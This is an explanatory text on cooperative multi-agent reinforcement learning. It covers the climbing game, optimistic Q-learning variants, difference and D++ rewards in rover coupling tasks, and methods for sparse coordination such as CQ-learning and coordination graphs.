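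Learners in larger environments show a similar preference. *Certifying cooperation* (2026), which generates cooperative tasks for multi-agent learning, confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. Relative overgeneralisation would produce that pattern, but agents may also choose a solo option because it is easier to discover. Researchers still use the climbing game as a test. *QSIM* (2026) runs a rearranged version and describes many algorithms as failing to hold the optimum or getting stuck at safer joint actions.

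### How the penalty raises the demand

Suppose agent 2 has given up c and now plays a with probability p and b otherwise. For agent 1, the best action, a, is worth 11p − 30(1 − p) = 41p − 30, and the safe action, c, is worth 0. So a beats c only if p is above 30/41, or about 73 per cent. The threshold for agent 2 is higher, at 36/47 or about 77 per cent, because c still earns 6 points when agent 1 plays b.

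If the penalty is m instead of 30, agent 1's bar becomes m/(11 + m), which is 50 per cent for a penalty of 11, 90 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 1,000. The best joint action still yields 11 and takes only two agents. But as the penalty grows, each agent's partner must already be more reliable before the agent has any reason to try its own half.

### A partner that keeps learning and exploring

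The value of b to agent 1 rises from −5.7 in the first random rounds to 6 once agent 2 settles on c, although the numbers in the table stay the same. This is a simple case of non-stationarity. The proofs that Q-learning converges for a lone robot assume fixed probabilities, which a learning partner changes. For this reason, Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, consider the single-agent framework inappropriate for several learners. They report limited progress on independent learning rules that provably converge in games with many states, and their own guarantees are for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

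Exploration creates a separate problem, because a partner's random move is not a change of policy but looks like one. If each of n robots explores with probability ε, all of them stick to their policies with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and so at least one explores with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each robot explores with probability ε = 0.1, at least one robot is exploring on 19 per cent of steps in a team of two, 41 per cent in a team of five and 88 per cent in a team of twenty. Large teams therefore need very low exploration rates for each robot. Matignon and colleagues simulated a surface of 270 actuators that together push an object, and set each actuator's exploration rate to 0.0005. Even then, at least one actuator explored on about 13 per cent of steps.

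If robot 2 adapts to a random move by robot 1, robot 1 then faces changed behaviour and may adapt to it, so the disturbance can spread. In one run of a climbing game with random rewards, Wei and Luke found that both agents valued the optimal action highest at around step 2,000 but had abandoned it for action c by about step 2,500. They attribute the loss to exploration because no other cause seemed plausible. They reduced such losses by switching exploration off once it had fallen to a set level, but the agents reach that level at different times, so one may still be exploring after the other has stopped.

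Harsher penalties limit how much agents can explore without abandoning the optimum, even after they have found it. Suppose agent 2 plays a except when it explores, which it does with probability ε by picking one of the three actions at random. In the climbing game with penalty m, agent 1 still values a above c only if ε is below 33/(27 + m). At the usual penalty of 30, agent 2 could explore on more than half of its moves. At 300 the limit is 10 per cent, and at 1,000 it is about 3 per cent.

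The usual practice of exploring often at first and rarely later ought to help. Ordinary Q-learners often control exploration with a temperature, a number that makes choices nearly random when high and nearly greedy when low. Matignon and colleagues tried several cooling schedules in the penalty game with k at −100, starting from a temperature of 5,000 and multiplying it by a fixed factor after every round.

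| Factor per round | Trials that reached an optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 62% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 97% |
| 0.998 | 73% |

Changing a parameter in the third decimal place is enough to turn near-certain success into failure in a quarter of trials. Tuning also has limits. In the climbing game, ordinary Q-learning reached the optimum only 16 per cent of the time, even with the best schedule found.

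### Learning less from bad results

If bad results come mostly from a partner's mistakes, a robot can change its Q-values less after bad results than after good ones. Three well-known methods do this while keeping the robots independent. In their rules, δ is the bracketed term in the Q-learning rule, r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a), which is positive when the result is better than expected. The last column applies each rule to the failed lift from the previous section, where robot 1 valued lifting at 3 and the team scored −4, so δ was −7.

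| Method | New estimate if δ > 0 | New estimate if δ < 0 | Value of lifting after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Q + αδ | Q + αδ | 2.3 |
| Distributed | Q + δ | Q | 3 |
| Hysteretic | Q + αδ | Q + βδ, with β smaller than α | 2.93 |
| Lenient | Q + αδ | Q + αδ with a probability that grows over time, otherwise Q | 3 early on, usually 2.3 later |

(α is 0.1 and β is 0.01.)

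Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, is fully optimistic. An agent's estimate for each action is the best result it has had so far, on the assumption that its partner will eventually learn to do its part. Once every combination in the climbing game has occurred, the estimates for a, b and c are 11, 7 and 5 for agent 1 and 11, 7 and 6 for agent 2, so both choose a. To keep the agents from settling on incompatible optima, a second rule lets an agent change its preferred action only when another action has a strictly higher estimate. In the penalty game, the first time both agents happen to play a, they both record 10 and commit to it. If they later get 10 by both playing c, that only ties with a, so neither switches.

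If nothing in the task is random and every robot sees the full state, this method provably finds an optimal joint policy. This holds even while the robots explore, because a teammate's random move can't lower an estimate. But the estimates must not start too high, because one that begins above the highest return possible in the task will never come down. Wei and Luke found that even their less extreme method quickly lost reliability in the climbing game when its estimates started above 10.

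Hysteretic Q-learning, an earlier proposal by Matignon and colleagues, keeps the downward corrections but makes them smaller. Suppose again that agent 2 mixes a and b in the climbing game. Agent 1's estimate Q for a rises by α(11 − Q) when agent 2 plays a, and falls by β(Q + 30) when agent 2 plays b. If β is a tenth of α, the rises and falls balance at an estimate above 0, the value of c, once agent 2 plays a more than 3/14 of the time. That threshold is about 21 per cent, compared with 73 per cent when α and β are equal.

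Lenient Q-learning ignores most downward corrections to its value estimates at first, which keeps them optimistic, and accepts more as learning proceeds, which makes them realistic. In Wei and Luke's version, every action in every state has its own temperature T, which starts at 50 and, in a one-state game, falls by half a per cent each time the agent takes that action. The agent accepts a downward correction with probability 1 − exp(−1/(θT)), where the designer chooses θ. With θ at 1, this probability is 2 per cent at the start, reaches 39 per cent when T has fallen to 2, and then approaches 100 per cent. In a longer task, the agent visits states near the start more often, so their temperatures would fall too early, before their value estimates reflected later rewards. The rule therefore passes some of the next state's temperature back to the current one.

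### Why optimism fails when rewards are random

Suppose the reward for b, b in the climbing game is either 14 or 0 with equal chance. Its average is still 7, and the reward for a, a is still 11. A distributed learner records 14 for b and prefers it permanently. A hysteretic learner also overestimates b, but by less. If both agents are playing b, the estimate Q settles where 0.1 × (14 − Q) equals 0.01 × Q, at about 12.7, which is also more than 11. Hysteretic agents may not end up preferring b, because early random play also brings the −30 penalties, which keep b's estimate down.

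The table below gives the percentage of runs that ended at the optimum. The first figure in each cell comes from Matignon and colleagues (500 trials per entry) and the second from Wei and Luke (10,000 trials). A dash means they did not test the method there. Each group tuned the methods separately, so small differences between the two figures mean little.

| Climbing game | Ordinary | Distributed | Hysteretic | Lenient |
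|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed rewards | 16 / 17 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | – / 100 |
| b, b random | – / 18 | 7 / 28 | 82 / 75 | – / 99 |
| every cell random | – / 18 | – / 39 | 0 / 26 | – / 90 |

In the 2012 comparison, ordinary Q-learning solved the penalty game with k at −100 and fixed rewards in 97 per cent of trials, and the two optimistic methods solved it in all of them. Matignon and colleagues left out lenient learning because they found it too hard to tune. Their best performer was recursive FMQ, which gives an action's highest reward more weight the more often that reward recurs. It reached the optimum in 100, 100 and 58 per cent of trials on the three climbing games, but it works only in games with a single state.

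Wei and Luke's 90 per cent on the hardest version is a real improvement, but they used a different value of θ for each game. They made the agents less forgiving as rewards became noisier, lowering θ from ten million when rewards were fixed to a thousand when one cell was random and ten when all were. A designer who doesn't know in advance how noisy a task is would have to set θ by trial and error.

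Tasks with several steps show the same split. In a small game with six states, the agents can take a safe route worth 7 or enter a state where they must pick matching actions, with a penalty of 100 if they differ. When rewards were fixed, distributed and hysteretic learners always found the better route, while ordinary Q-learners found it in 6 per cent of trials. When Matignon and colleagues made the safe reward 14 or 0 at random, distributed learners never found the better route, hysteretic learners found it in 39 per cent of trials and ordinary learners in 12 per cent. In Wei and Luke's game, where the transitions between states were random, ordinary Q-learning succeeded in 53 per cent of trials, more than distributed (23) or hysteretic learning (27) but less than lenient learning (73).

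Another of the 2012 experiments might worry a robot designer more, because it penalized collisions, which would damage real machines. Two simulated predators on a 10-by-10 grid earned 10 points for catching a prey together and lost 50 whenever they ended up in the same cell or one of them pounced without support. Their moves went astray a fifth of the time. After training, hysteretic learners made around 40 captures per 1,000 steps and distributed learners about 25, while ordinary Q-learners made the fewest. But the ordinary learners also incurred the fewest penalties, 2,325 over the last 1,000 trials, against 3,333 for hysteretic and 6,109 for distributed learners. Hysteretic and distributed learners discount failures so that they don't abandon a good joint action too soon, but this leads them to discount collisions as well.

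### What neural networks changed

These methods all originally used tables with one entry per state and action. Robots with cameras almost never see the same state twice, so later versions replace the table with a neural network. The hysteretic rule, which uses a smaller learning rate for negative errors, applies directly to the network. Leniency is harder to adapt because it kept a temperature for each state in the table. Amato describes a version that compresses each state into a short code, keeps temperatures for the codes, and stores the degree of leniency with each remembered experience. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested this version on a simulated task in which agents carry an object together. With random rewards, lenient learners were more likely than hysteretic ones to converge to the optimal policy, in line with the results from small games.

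The stored experience that deep Q-learners train on also makes non-stationarity worse, because much of it involves partners that have since changed their behaviour.

*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2018) extends the climbing game into a longer task to test whether the remedies still work. Two simulated firefighters move through a grid, and each must make one irrevocable choice. Their choices determine the outcome, with payoffs ordered as in the climbing game. Hysteretic and lenient learners mostly reached good joint policies in a layout where the agents could see each other while choosing. Both methods reached worse policies when the agents chose out of each other's sight. The payoffs were the same in both layouts, so the loss came from the agents' inability to watch each other decide.

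Palmer and colleagues' own remedy drops bad episodes entirely. For each of the main choices, an agent estimates the range of total rewards from episodes without miscoordination and discards any episode outside that range. It can then average the remaining episodes in the ordinary way, without treating a lucky reward of 14 as typical. The method consistently found the best joint policy in both layouts, with fixed and with random rewards. However, it relies on miscoordination producing rewards that differ from those caused by ordinary bad luck. In a task where a dropped table and a slipping gripper reduced the reward by about the same amount, the range could not be used to distinguish them.

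Random rewards were still a problem several years later. In *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2023) tested the object-carrying task again with several kinds of random reward, including rare but large ones. Deep learners with ordinary, hysteretic and lenient updates all struggled. Agents built on a model of human memory, which weights past outcomes by how recent and frequent they are, learned faster and coordinated better.

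### What theory guarantees

Claus and Boutilier stated a convergence result for Q-learners that repeatedly play a one-state game with a shared reward. If learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, the agents keep trying every action, and exploration fades to zero, the probability that they are playing an equilibrium approaches 1. This holds for independent learners and for those that track their partner's actions. The result doesn't specify which equilibrium they reach, so (b, b) in the climbing game satisfies it. Convergence may also take impractically long, because the agents correct their choices more slowly as exploration fades. For tasks with many states and private observations, Amato describes the conditions under which independent Q-learning would converge, and what it would converge to, as an open question.

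Policy-gradient methods have a firmer footing. The simplest, REINFORCE, waits until the end of an episode and then changes robot i's policy parameters ψᵢ by

ψᵢ ← ψᵢ + α G ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

for each action it took, where G is the total team reward from that step onward (leaving discounting aside). Robots that act separately have a joint policy equal to the product of their own policies, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only one term of the sum contains ψᵢ. So when every robot applies the rule to the same episodes at the same time, the team as a whole takes exactly the step that a central computer would calculate for the same set of policies. The partners' learning is then part of a single climb up a single hill, and under mild assumptions the climb ends at a local optimum. Amato stresses that the guarantee lapses if the robots use different algorithms or update at different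 times, although the methods may still work.

In a one-shot game such as the climbing game, a local optimum is also an equilibrium. The expected reward is linear in each agent's own action probabilities, so if a different action were better for one agent, even a small shift towards it would raise the reward.

It need not be the best equilibrium. Let both agents play a with probability x and b otherwise. The expected reward is

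11x² − 60x(1 − x) + 7(1 − x)² = 7 − 74x + 78x²

The team's expected reward is 7 when both agents always play b. It falls to about −10.5 when each plays a with probability x = 0.47, and returns to 7 only when x reaches 0.95. Agents that start with x below 0.47 end up always playing b, even though every update follows the team's true gradient. Only agents that already play a about half the time or more reach the reward of 11. Training with team-wide information doesn't remove the problem, because a perfect centralised critic would give the same gradient. According to Amato, no known multi-agent learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach the global optimum when robots have only partial views of the state.

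## What happens as more robots must act at the same time?

The climbing game has only two agents, so it cannot show how learning changes when a task needs more. The rover domain can, because its designer sets the coupling factor, which is the number of rovers needed to observe a point of interest. *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration* (Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer, 2014) describes the original version, in which rovers drive across another planet towards points of interest and one rover is enough to observe each point. A second observation of the same point adds nothing, so the best plan is to spread out. With a higher coupling factor, a group that is one rover short earns no reward, so the rovers have to form groups of the right size before the groups spread out.

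### Changing only the number of partners

Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues (2020) used this task with coupling factors from 1 to 7 in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination*. The simulated rovers do not know the coupling factor and have to infer it from their rewards. Each rover takes 72 readings, one for points of interest and one for other rovers in each 10-degree sector around it. A higher coupling factor does not add readings or make it harder to drive to a point, so Khadka and colleagues attribute any loss of performance at higher factors to the team objective alone.

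When more rovers must observe each point at the same time, even a perfectly coordinated team may observe fewer points. Twelve rovers, for example, can form four groups of three but only two groups of six. Adding rovers to make up for this enlarges the set of joint actions.

The main difficulty is finding the first success. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each untrained rover independently has a 0.2 probability of being at a given point at a given moment.

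| Rovers needed | Chance that all are there | Average number of attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 125 |
| 7 | about 0.000013 | 78,125 |

One rover's improvement also becomes very hard to detect. If a rover doubles its chance of being at the point from 0.2 to 0.4, the team's chance of success doubles too, but this adds 0.2 when the task needs one rover and only 0.000013 when it needs seven. If the other six were already at the point 90 per cent of the time, the same improvement would add 0.11. Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer (2019), in *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, call this a causality dilemma, because one agent cannot learn until the others do the right thing, which they will not do until they have learned.

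Real rovers do not act independently, and those that start close together and head for the nearest point may well arrive together. Spare rovers also improve the odds that enough will arrive at once, but a centralised critic does not. Although it receives data from every rover, those data contain no evidence that one joint action is better than another if no group has ever been large enough to earn a reward.

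### Where team training broke down

Khadka and colleagues compared their own method, Multiagent Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (MERL), with three baselines. These were MADDPG, then the leading team-trained method; MATD3, a variant with a more stable learning rule; and an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of teams and keeps the teams that score best. The team reward was the percentage of points observed by the end of an episode. They ran each method five times with different random seeds. They also counted the training steps of every team in a population, so that the evolutionary methods would not benefit from uncounted training.

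MERL outscored the baselines at couplings of 1, 3 and 7. The baselines' performance dropped sharply beyond 3, while MERL still learned at 7. The plotted results cover only those three values, so they don't show whether the baselines failed at 4 or kept working up to 6.

At a coupling of 3, even robots trained with MERL observed only 48 per cent of the points after 2 million steps. The plain evolutionary algorithm reached 30 per cent with its best population size, and evolution strategies, a related method, reached 10 per cent, both after 100 million steps.

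The rovers' paths suggest that those trained with MADDPG on a mixture of local and team rewards were already failing to coordinate at a coupling of 3. In the episode that Khadka and colleagues illustrate, MERL's rovers formed two groups of three at the start, went to different points and observed three of the four points. The MADDPG rovers observed none. They had learned to find points and drive to them, but some went alone and others moved about apparently at random.

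### Learning to drive and learning to team up

The local reward in these experiments is the negative of a rover's distance to its nearest point. It helps a rover learn to drive by giving it feedback at every step, but it does not reflect what the team needs. Khadka and colleagues give an example with two rovers and two points. Rover 1 can reach either point but is closer to the second, while rover 2 can reach only the second. The local reward encourages both rovers to go to the second point, although the team needs rover 1 to take the longer trip to the first.

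One compromise is to add the two rewards, with a weight on the team reward. In the two-rover test, a learner trained on this sum learned to drive, but rover 1 still went to the nearer point. In the larger task, Khadka and colleagues tried a range of weights with MATD3, and none produced any progress.

The arithmetic above suggests why no fixed weight would work. Before the first success, the team reward is zero whatever its weight. After a few lucky successes, the right weight keeps changing as the partners improve. With a coupling of 7, if each of a rover's six partners is at the point a fifth of the time, all six are there with probability 0.000064. The team reward would then need a weight of about 15,600 to be worth 1 on average to a rover that goes there. Once the partners are reliable, that same weight makes the team reward worth thousands, and the distance reward would have little influence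 on a rover that still drives badly.

MERL avoids the mixture by giving each reward to a different learning process. One process trains a single team by policy gradients, using only the distance reward. The other keeps a population of ten teams and uses only the team reward, in repeated rounds:

1. Every team in the population attempts the task, and its team reward becomes its fitness score.
2. The four fittest teams survive unchanged. The algorithm fills the remaining places by selecting teams, combining their network weights with those of the fittest, and making random changes.
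3. A copy of the gradient-trained team periodically replaces the weakest team in the population.

The gradient learner trains on stored experience from all the teams. The population receives rovers that can already drive, so it mainly has to find which of them should go where. If the copied team coordinates badly, it scores poorly and selection removes it.

Khadka and colleagues checked how often these copies survived selection, compared with the 47 per cent expected if copies were ranked at random. In the rover domain, the population benefited heavily from the copies early in training and less later, which fits the idea that the gradient learner supplies basic skills. In a different game, where the team had to reach a target while an opponent pushed it away, selection discarded almost every copy, and plain evolution slightly outperformed MERL.

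The coupling experiments included no independent learner. MADDPG and MATD3 have critics with team-wide information, and the evolutionary algorithm selects whole teams. The results therefore show a limit of team training, but they can't be used to compare it with independent learning. MERL has elements of both. Its gradient learner uses one rover's observation, action and distance reward at a time, much as independent learners with shared weights would, and only its evolutionary process uses the team's score.

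### Giving each rover its own credit

Another approach keeps a single learning process but changes the reward. Yliniemi and colleagues say a robot's reward should be aligned with the team's goal, so that a robot that raises its own reward also helps the team, and sensitive to that robot's actions. The team reward is perfectly aligned, but in a team of 100 a robot may be responsible for only 1 per cent of it. A local reward for each photograph of an interesting rock is sensitive, but the team could end up with hundreds of photographs of the same rock.

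The difference reward, the idea behind COMA's baseline, aims for both. If z is what all the robots did and G is the team reward, robot i receives

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without robot i)

Nothing robot i does affects the second term, so it can raise Dᵢ only by raising G. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other robots. This works well when one rover can observe a point alone. With a coupling of 3, one or two rovers at a point earn the team nothing, and removing one doesn't change that, so their difference rewards are zero. They receive a reward only after three rovers have reached the point together by chance, which is the hardest part of the problem.

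Rockefeller and colleagues gave 30 rovers eight points and a coupling of 6. Each rover had its own population of 50 neural networks, which evolved separately from those of its teammates. There was no shared critic, so this is the closest that these rover studies come to independent learning, although evolution replaces the usual learning rules. When training started at the full coupling, the signal vanished completely, and the rovers' average score over 50 trials was zero with either reward.

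The rovers learned when the task became harder in stages, a method called curriculum learning. One curriculum raised the coupling from 1 to 6 over 2,000 generations. Another kept the coupling at 6 but started the rovers and points in an area a fifth as wide, then enlarged the area in steps.

| Training | Score with team reward | Score with difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full task from the start | 0 | 0 |
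| Coupling raised in steps | 9 | 14 |
| Area enlarged in steps | 10 | 14 |

The second curriculum did about as well as the first without reducing the number of partners. Rovers meet more often in a small area, so this result supports the view that the main obstacle is how rarely they meet by chance. The difference reward had no effect on the full task, but became useful once the rovers had some successes to learn from.

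### Imagined partners

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, found a way to reward a rover before its partners arrive. Their method calculates what the team would have earned if n copies of the rover had been standing beside it:

D++ᵢ(n) = [ G(z with n copies of robot i added) − G(z) ] / n

Zerbel and Tumer explain in *The Power of Suggestion* that dividing by n lets a rover distinguish tasks that need one more partner from those that need many. Setting n to −1, which amounts to removing the rover, gives the ordinary difference reward. The algorithm needs both rewards because adding imagined copies of the rover doesn't help once enough real partners are present. It first compares the difference reward with the D++ reward for many copies. If the copies offer no improvement, it keeps the difference reward. Otherwise, it adds copies one at a time until the reward rises.

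Suppose a point is worth 10 and needs three rovers, and ignore how far each rover is from it.

| Rovers at the point | Team reward | Difference reward for each | Reward for each under D++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With a coupling of 7, a lone rover would still receive 10/6, or about 1.7. The first useful signal therefore shrinks slowly as the coupling rises, while the chance of a real success falls by a factor of five with each extra rover required. Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested 12 robots at couplings of 3 and 6, and D++ outperformed both the team reward and the difference reward.

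The table also shows a weakness of D++. If four rovers split into two pairs at different points, each receives 10 while the team earns nothing. A rover that moves to complete the other group still receives 10, so it gains nothing by moving. In the experiments, the reward also depends on distance, and random variation can break such ties, but D++ still gives up some alignment to provide an earlier signal.

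Copies of a robot are also the wrong imagined partners when a point needs different kinds of robot. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019) found in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* that standard D++ failed to learn coordination in a team with three types of rover. Their version records which types of imagined partner have produced a reward and favours those types later. It outperformed choosing partner types at random by more than 40 per cent.

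A more basic limitation is the need to calculate G for situations that never occurred. A simulator can do this, but a robot in the field may learn only the score for what happened. *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models* (Dixit, Airiau and Tumer, 2020) replaces the true function with a statistical estimate that includes a measure of its uncertainty. The imagined partners earn a bonus where the estimate is uncertain, which encourages rovers to try new combinations.

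At a coupling of 2, the uncertainty-based method and a neural network trained to predict the reward both performed about as well as D++ with the true reward function. At higher couplings, the neural network failed because it had been trained on too few successes, while the uncertainty-based method declined only slightly up to a coupling of 9. However, Dixit and colleagues reduced the number of points as the coupling rose, to leave the rovers enough time, so the small decline doesn't measure the effect of coupling alone.

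The bonus for uncertain places could even beat the true function. In one layout, the rovers started inside a ring of points worth 5 each, with a ring of points worth 15 each further out. Each point needed three rovers. Under standard D++, the rovers settled on the inner ring because a rover that left a working group lowered the score, which is the same trap as in the climbing game. The bonus was enough to draw rovers out of it.

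### Rewarding joint exploration

*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) also aims to improve exploration, but without calculating rewards for imagined partners. It adds a bonus to MAPPO, so the rovers have a centralised critic during training. The usual novelty bonus treats each rover's observations separately, so several rovers may explore the same area without ever trying a useful combination. The counterfactual conditional likelihood (CCL) reward takes teammates' observations into account.

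At each step, a fixed random network compresses every rover's observation into four numbers. The method joins these into a description of the whole team and compares it with the descriptions stored earlier in the episode. It then makes a second, counterfactual description in which rover i still has its previous observation while its teammates have their current ones. The distances from the two team descriptions to their stored neighbours set a common search radius. Within that radius, the method counts how many of rover i's stored observations resemble its current one (m) and how many resemble its previous one (m′). The raw score is

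ψ(m + 1) − ψ(m′ + 1)

where ψ, the digamma function, grows roughly like a logarithm.

According to the accompanying explanation, observations earn a higher reward when they fit the team's joint behaviour better than the counterfactual ones do. But the published algorithm reverses the sign of the raw score before converting it into a positive bonus. The bonus is about 1.31 if the current observation has three neighbours and the previous one has nine, and about 0.31 if the counts are swapped. The algorithm as written therefore favours a move to a less familiar observation, where familiarity depends partly on the teammates' positions.

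The rover experiments also multiply the bonus by a point's value when a rover comes within range of that point. A lone rover can therefore earn some reward at a valuable point before its partners arrive, much as it can under D++.

The experiments used two layouts, with ten runs for each setting. With two points, the couplings were 3, 4 and 5 for teams of 6, 8 and 10 rovers, respectively. Rovers with only the separate novelty bonus scored moderately, and those using CCL did better at every coupling. In some settings, rovers with a mixture of the two bonuses learned even faster.

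With a single distant point, between 3 and 6 rovers had to observe it together (the coupling), and the team had exactly that many. Without spare rovers, a team is much less likely to succeed by chance. The team's score could only be 0 or 1. Rovers with the separate novelty bonus failed to observe the point despite their centralised critic, whereas CCL teams scored highly. The mixture's extra benefit was smaller here than with two points.

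CCL's estimates of familiarity become less accurate as the team grows, which could limit it in the large teams that high couplings require. The experiments compared CCL only with the separate novelty bonus and the mixture, and stopped at a coupling of 6, so it is unknown whether CCL would outperform MERL or D++.

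## Can robots cooperate only where they need to?

A rover task with a coupling factor of seven needs the whole group at once, but many robots rarely face such tasks. De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé's *Adaptive State Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of automated guided vehicles, which have to take account of each other around the entrance of a corridor but can plan independently when they are far apart. If each vehicle always tracks all the others, it spends most of its learning on combinations of positions that don't affect what it should do.

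Partial cooperation is meant to avoid that waste. The designer has to decide what the robots share, when and with whom, and whose rewards each robot tries to increase. These decisions are largely separate. For example, two robots can exchange camera images continuously while each works for its own reward, or work for one team reward and exchange information only at doorways.

### What to share

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) compared several kinds of sharing among hunters that use Q-learning to catch randomly moving prey in a simulated grid. Each hunter sees only the cells around it, and its state is the relative position of the nearest prey.

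The simplest thing to share is what a hunter currently sees. Tan first gave a lone hunter a scout that wandered at random, could not catch prey, and reported what it saw. The hunter used the scout's report only when it saw no prey itself. The scout helped it catch prey in fewer steps, and helped more when it could see farther. Two hunters that scouted for each other also did better than independent hunters if they could see far enough. At the shortest range, sharing worsened their performance in training, because a short-sighted hunter could not stay with its prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

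Hunters can also share what they have learned. In experiments where either hunter could catch the prey alone, Tan had two hunters use a single policy, average their separate policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps, or replay each other's successful hunts. All three methods sped up learning over the first 500 trials, and none was clearly better than the others. Learning from episodes of an expert hunter that always took the shortest path helped even more. But the sharing hunters eventually reached the same level as independent ones.

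Sharing made a lasting difference when a catch required both hunters to be in the prey's cell or next to it. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters often chased different ones, and their results kept fluctuating. Hunters that could see their partner's position learned more slowly at first but overtook the independent hunters early in a run of 10,000 trials. Hunters that also exchanged sensations started slowest but had the best final results. Seeing the partner helped even with only one prey, and Tan interpreted this as evidence that the hunters had learned better ways to approach it together.

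The slow start comes from the larger number of states. If a hunter sees two cells in each direction, the nearest prey can be in any of 25 positions, and "nothing in sight" adds one more state. Tracking a partner's position in the same way raises the total from 26 to 676, and a second partner raises it to 17,576. Communication also adds overhead. With 26 states and four moves, a policy contains 104 values, so a hunter that sends its policy every 10 steps sends about ten values per step on average. Two hunters that share a single policy need to send only the current sensation, action and reward.

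However, more information about teammates does not always improve hunting. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compared independent and centralised Q-learning in a predator–prey grid where agents had limited speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage and often did worse, even though the agents could observe everything.

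Sharing a policy can also do lasting harm. In *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Berenji and Vengerov simulated agents that choose which of ten short-lived opportunities to pursue on a 20-by-20 grid. When each agent had its own grid, K agents that updated one shared policy for N steps outperformed K independent agents that each trained for K × N steps. When the agents worked on the same grid, those with a shared policy did much worse than independent ones. Berenji and Vengerov attribute this to a loss of diversity. Agents with identical preferences are probably more likely to pursue the same opportunity.

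### When to take account of another robot

Models of sparse interaction assume that robots affect each other in only a few situations. Elsewhere, the transition function T and the reward function R split into one part per robot, as they do when two robots sweep separate rooms. Coordinating Q-learning, or CQ-learning, tries to find the exceptions:

1. Each robot first learns the task alone, which gives it a set of Q-values and a record of the rewards to expect.
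2. The robots then work together. Each still uses only its own state, but runs a statistical test to check whether its rewards have departed from those it earned alone.
3. If they have changed in some state, the robot starts recording the other robot's position whenever it is there, and tests which positions go with the change.
4. The robot adds those positions to its description of that state. "At the corridor entrance" now has a separate version for "at the corridor entrance while robot 2 is at the far end".
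5. Whenever the robot returns to the entrance, it checks where robot 2 is. If robot 2 is at the far end, the robot uses the new, joint entry. Otherwise it acts as it would alone.

The joint entry needs its own learning rule. If s is robot 1's position, u is robot 2's position and s′ is robot 1's next position, the rule has the form

Q_joint(s, u, a) ← Q_joint(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q_joint(s, u, a) ]

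The robot takes the value of the next state from its solo table, so it does not need joint values for what happens after the encounter. This works well if the robots soon separate, but the solo value is misleading if one conflict leads straight into another.

Suppose there are 100 positions and four moves. A robot's solo table has 400 entries, while a table that always includes its partner's position has 40,000. If only ten pairs of positions require coordination, CQ-learning needs 440 entries. If all 10,000 pairs do, it builds the full joint table in addition to the solo one, and its tests take extra time.

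The method also requires the robot to have its partner's position when the two need to coordinate. If robot 2 reports its position by radio and the report does not arrive, robot 1 may fall back on its solo behaviour in a situation where that behaviour fails. Later work has combined CQ-learning with shields, which block unsafe actions before a robot carries them out.

CQ-learning detects conflicts from immediate rewards, which can be too late. Two robots that enter a narrow alley from opposite ends may receive normal rewards until they meet in the middle, even though the mistake was entering the alley several steps earlier. De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé (2011), in *Solving Delayed Coordination Problems in MAS*, proposed Future Coordinating Q-learning (FCQ-learning) to address this problem.

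FCQ-learning first compares a robot's Q-values when other robots are present with those it learned alone. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether a sample fits a given distribution. Q-values include later rewards, so a jam in the alley eventually lowers the value of entering it. Where the test detects a change, the robot records the total reward from that state to the end of the episode, along with the other robot's position. Suppose entering the alley usually leads to a total of about 20, but only about 10 when robot 2 is approaching the other end. A second test detects this difference, and the robot adds robot 2's approach to its description of the entrance. The robot also keeps a confidence value for each addition and updates it on every visit.

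Robots that have not first trained alone can collect samples for every state and action from the start. De Hauwere and colleagues point out that this produces far more data to test, most of it irrelevant. Their 2011 paper describes the algorithm but gives no experimental results. Longer delays should make detection harder, because more unrelated events affect the total reward between the mistake and the end of the episode.

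### With whom to coordinate

Even when a robot needs to coordinate, it may need to do so with only one or two teammates. A coordination graph represents these relationships by drawing an edge between each pair of robots whose actions affect each other. The team's value is then

Q(s, a) = Σ fᵢ(s, aᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ)

The first sum has one value function per robot and the second has one per edge. As *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) notes, a graph without edges gives VDN. With an edge between two table-carriers, the pairwise function can represent the scores 10, −4, −4 and 0 exactly, which no sum of separate values can do. Edges can therefore help avoid relative overgeneralisation.

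Suppose seven robots stand in a line, with six actions each, and each robot affects only its immediate neighbours. The line has six edges, one for each pair of neighbours, and each edge needs a value for all 6 × 6 = 36 combinations of the pair's actions. The graph therefore needs 6 × 36 = 216 pairwise values per state. Separate values for the individual robots would add 7 × 6 = 42. A full joint table, which has a value for every combination of all seven robots' actions, needs 6⁷ = 279,936 per state.

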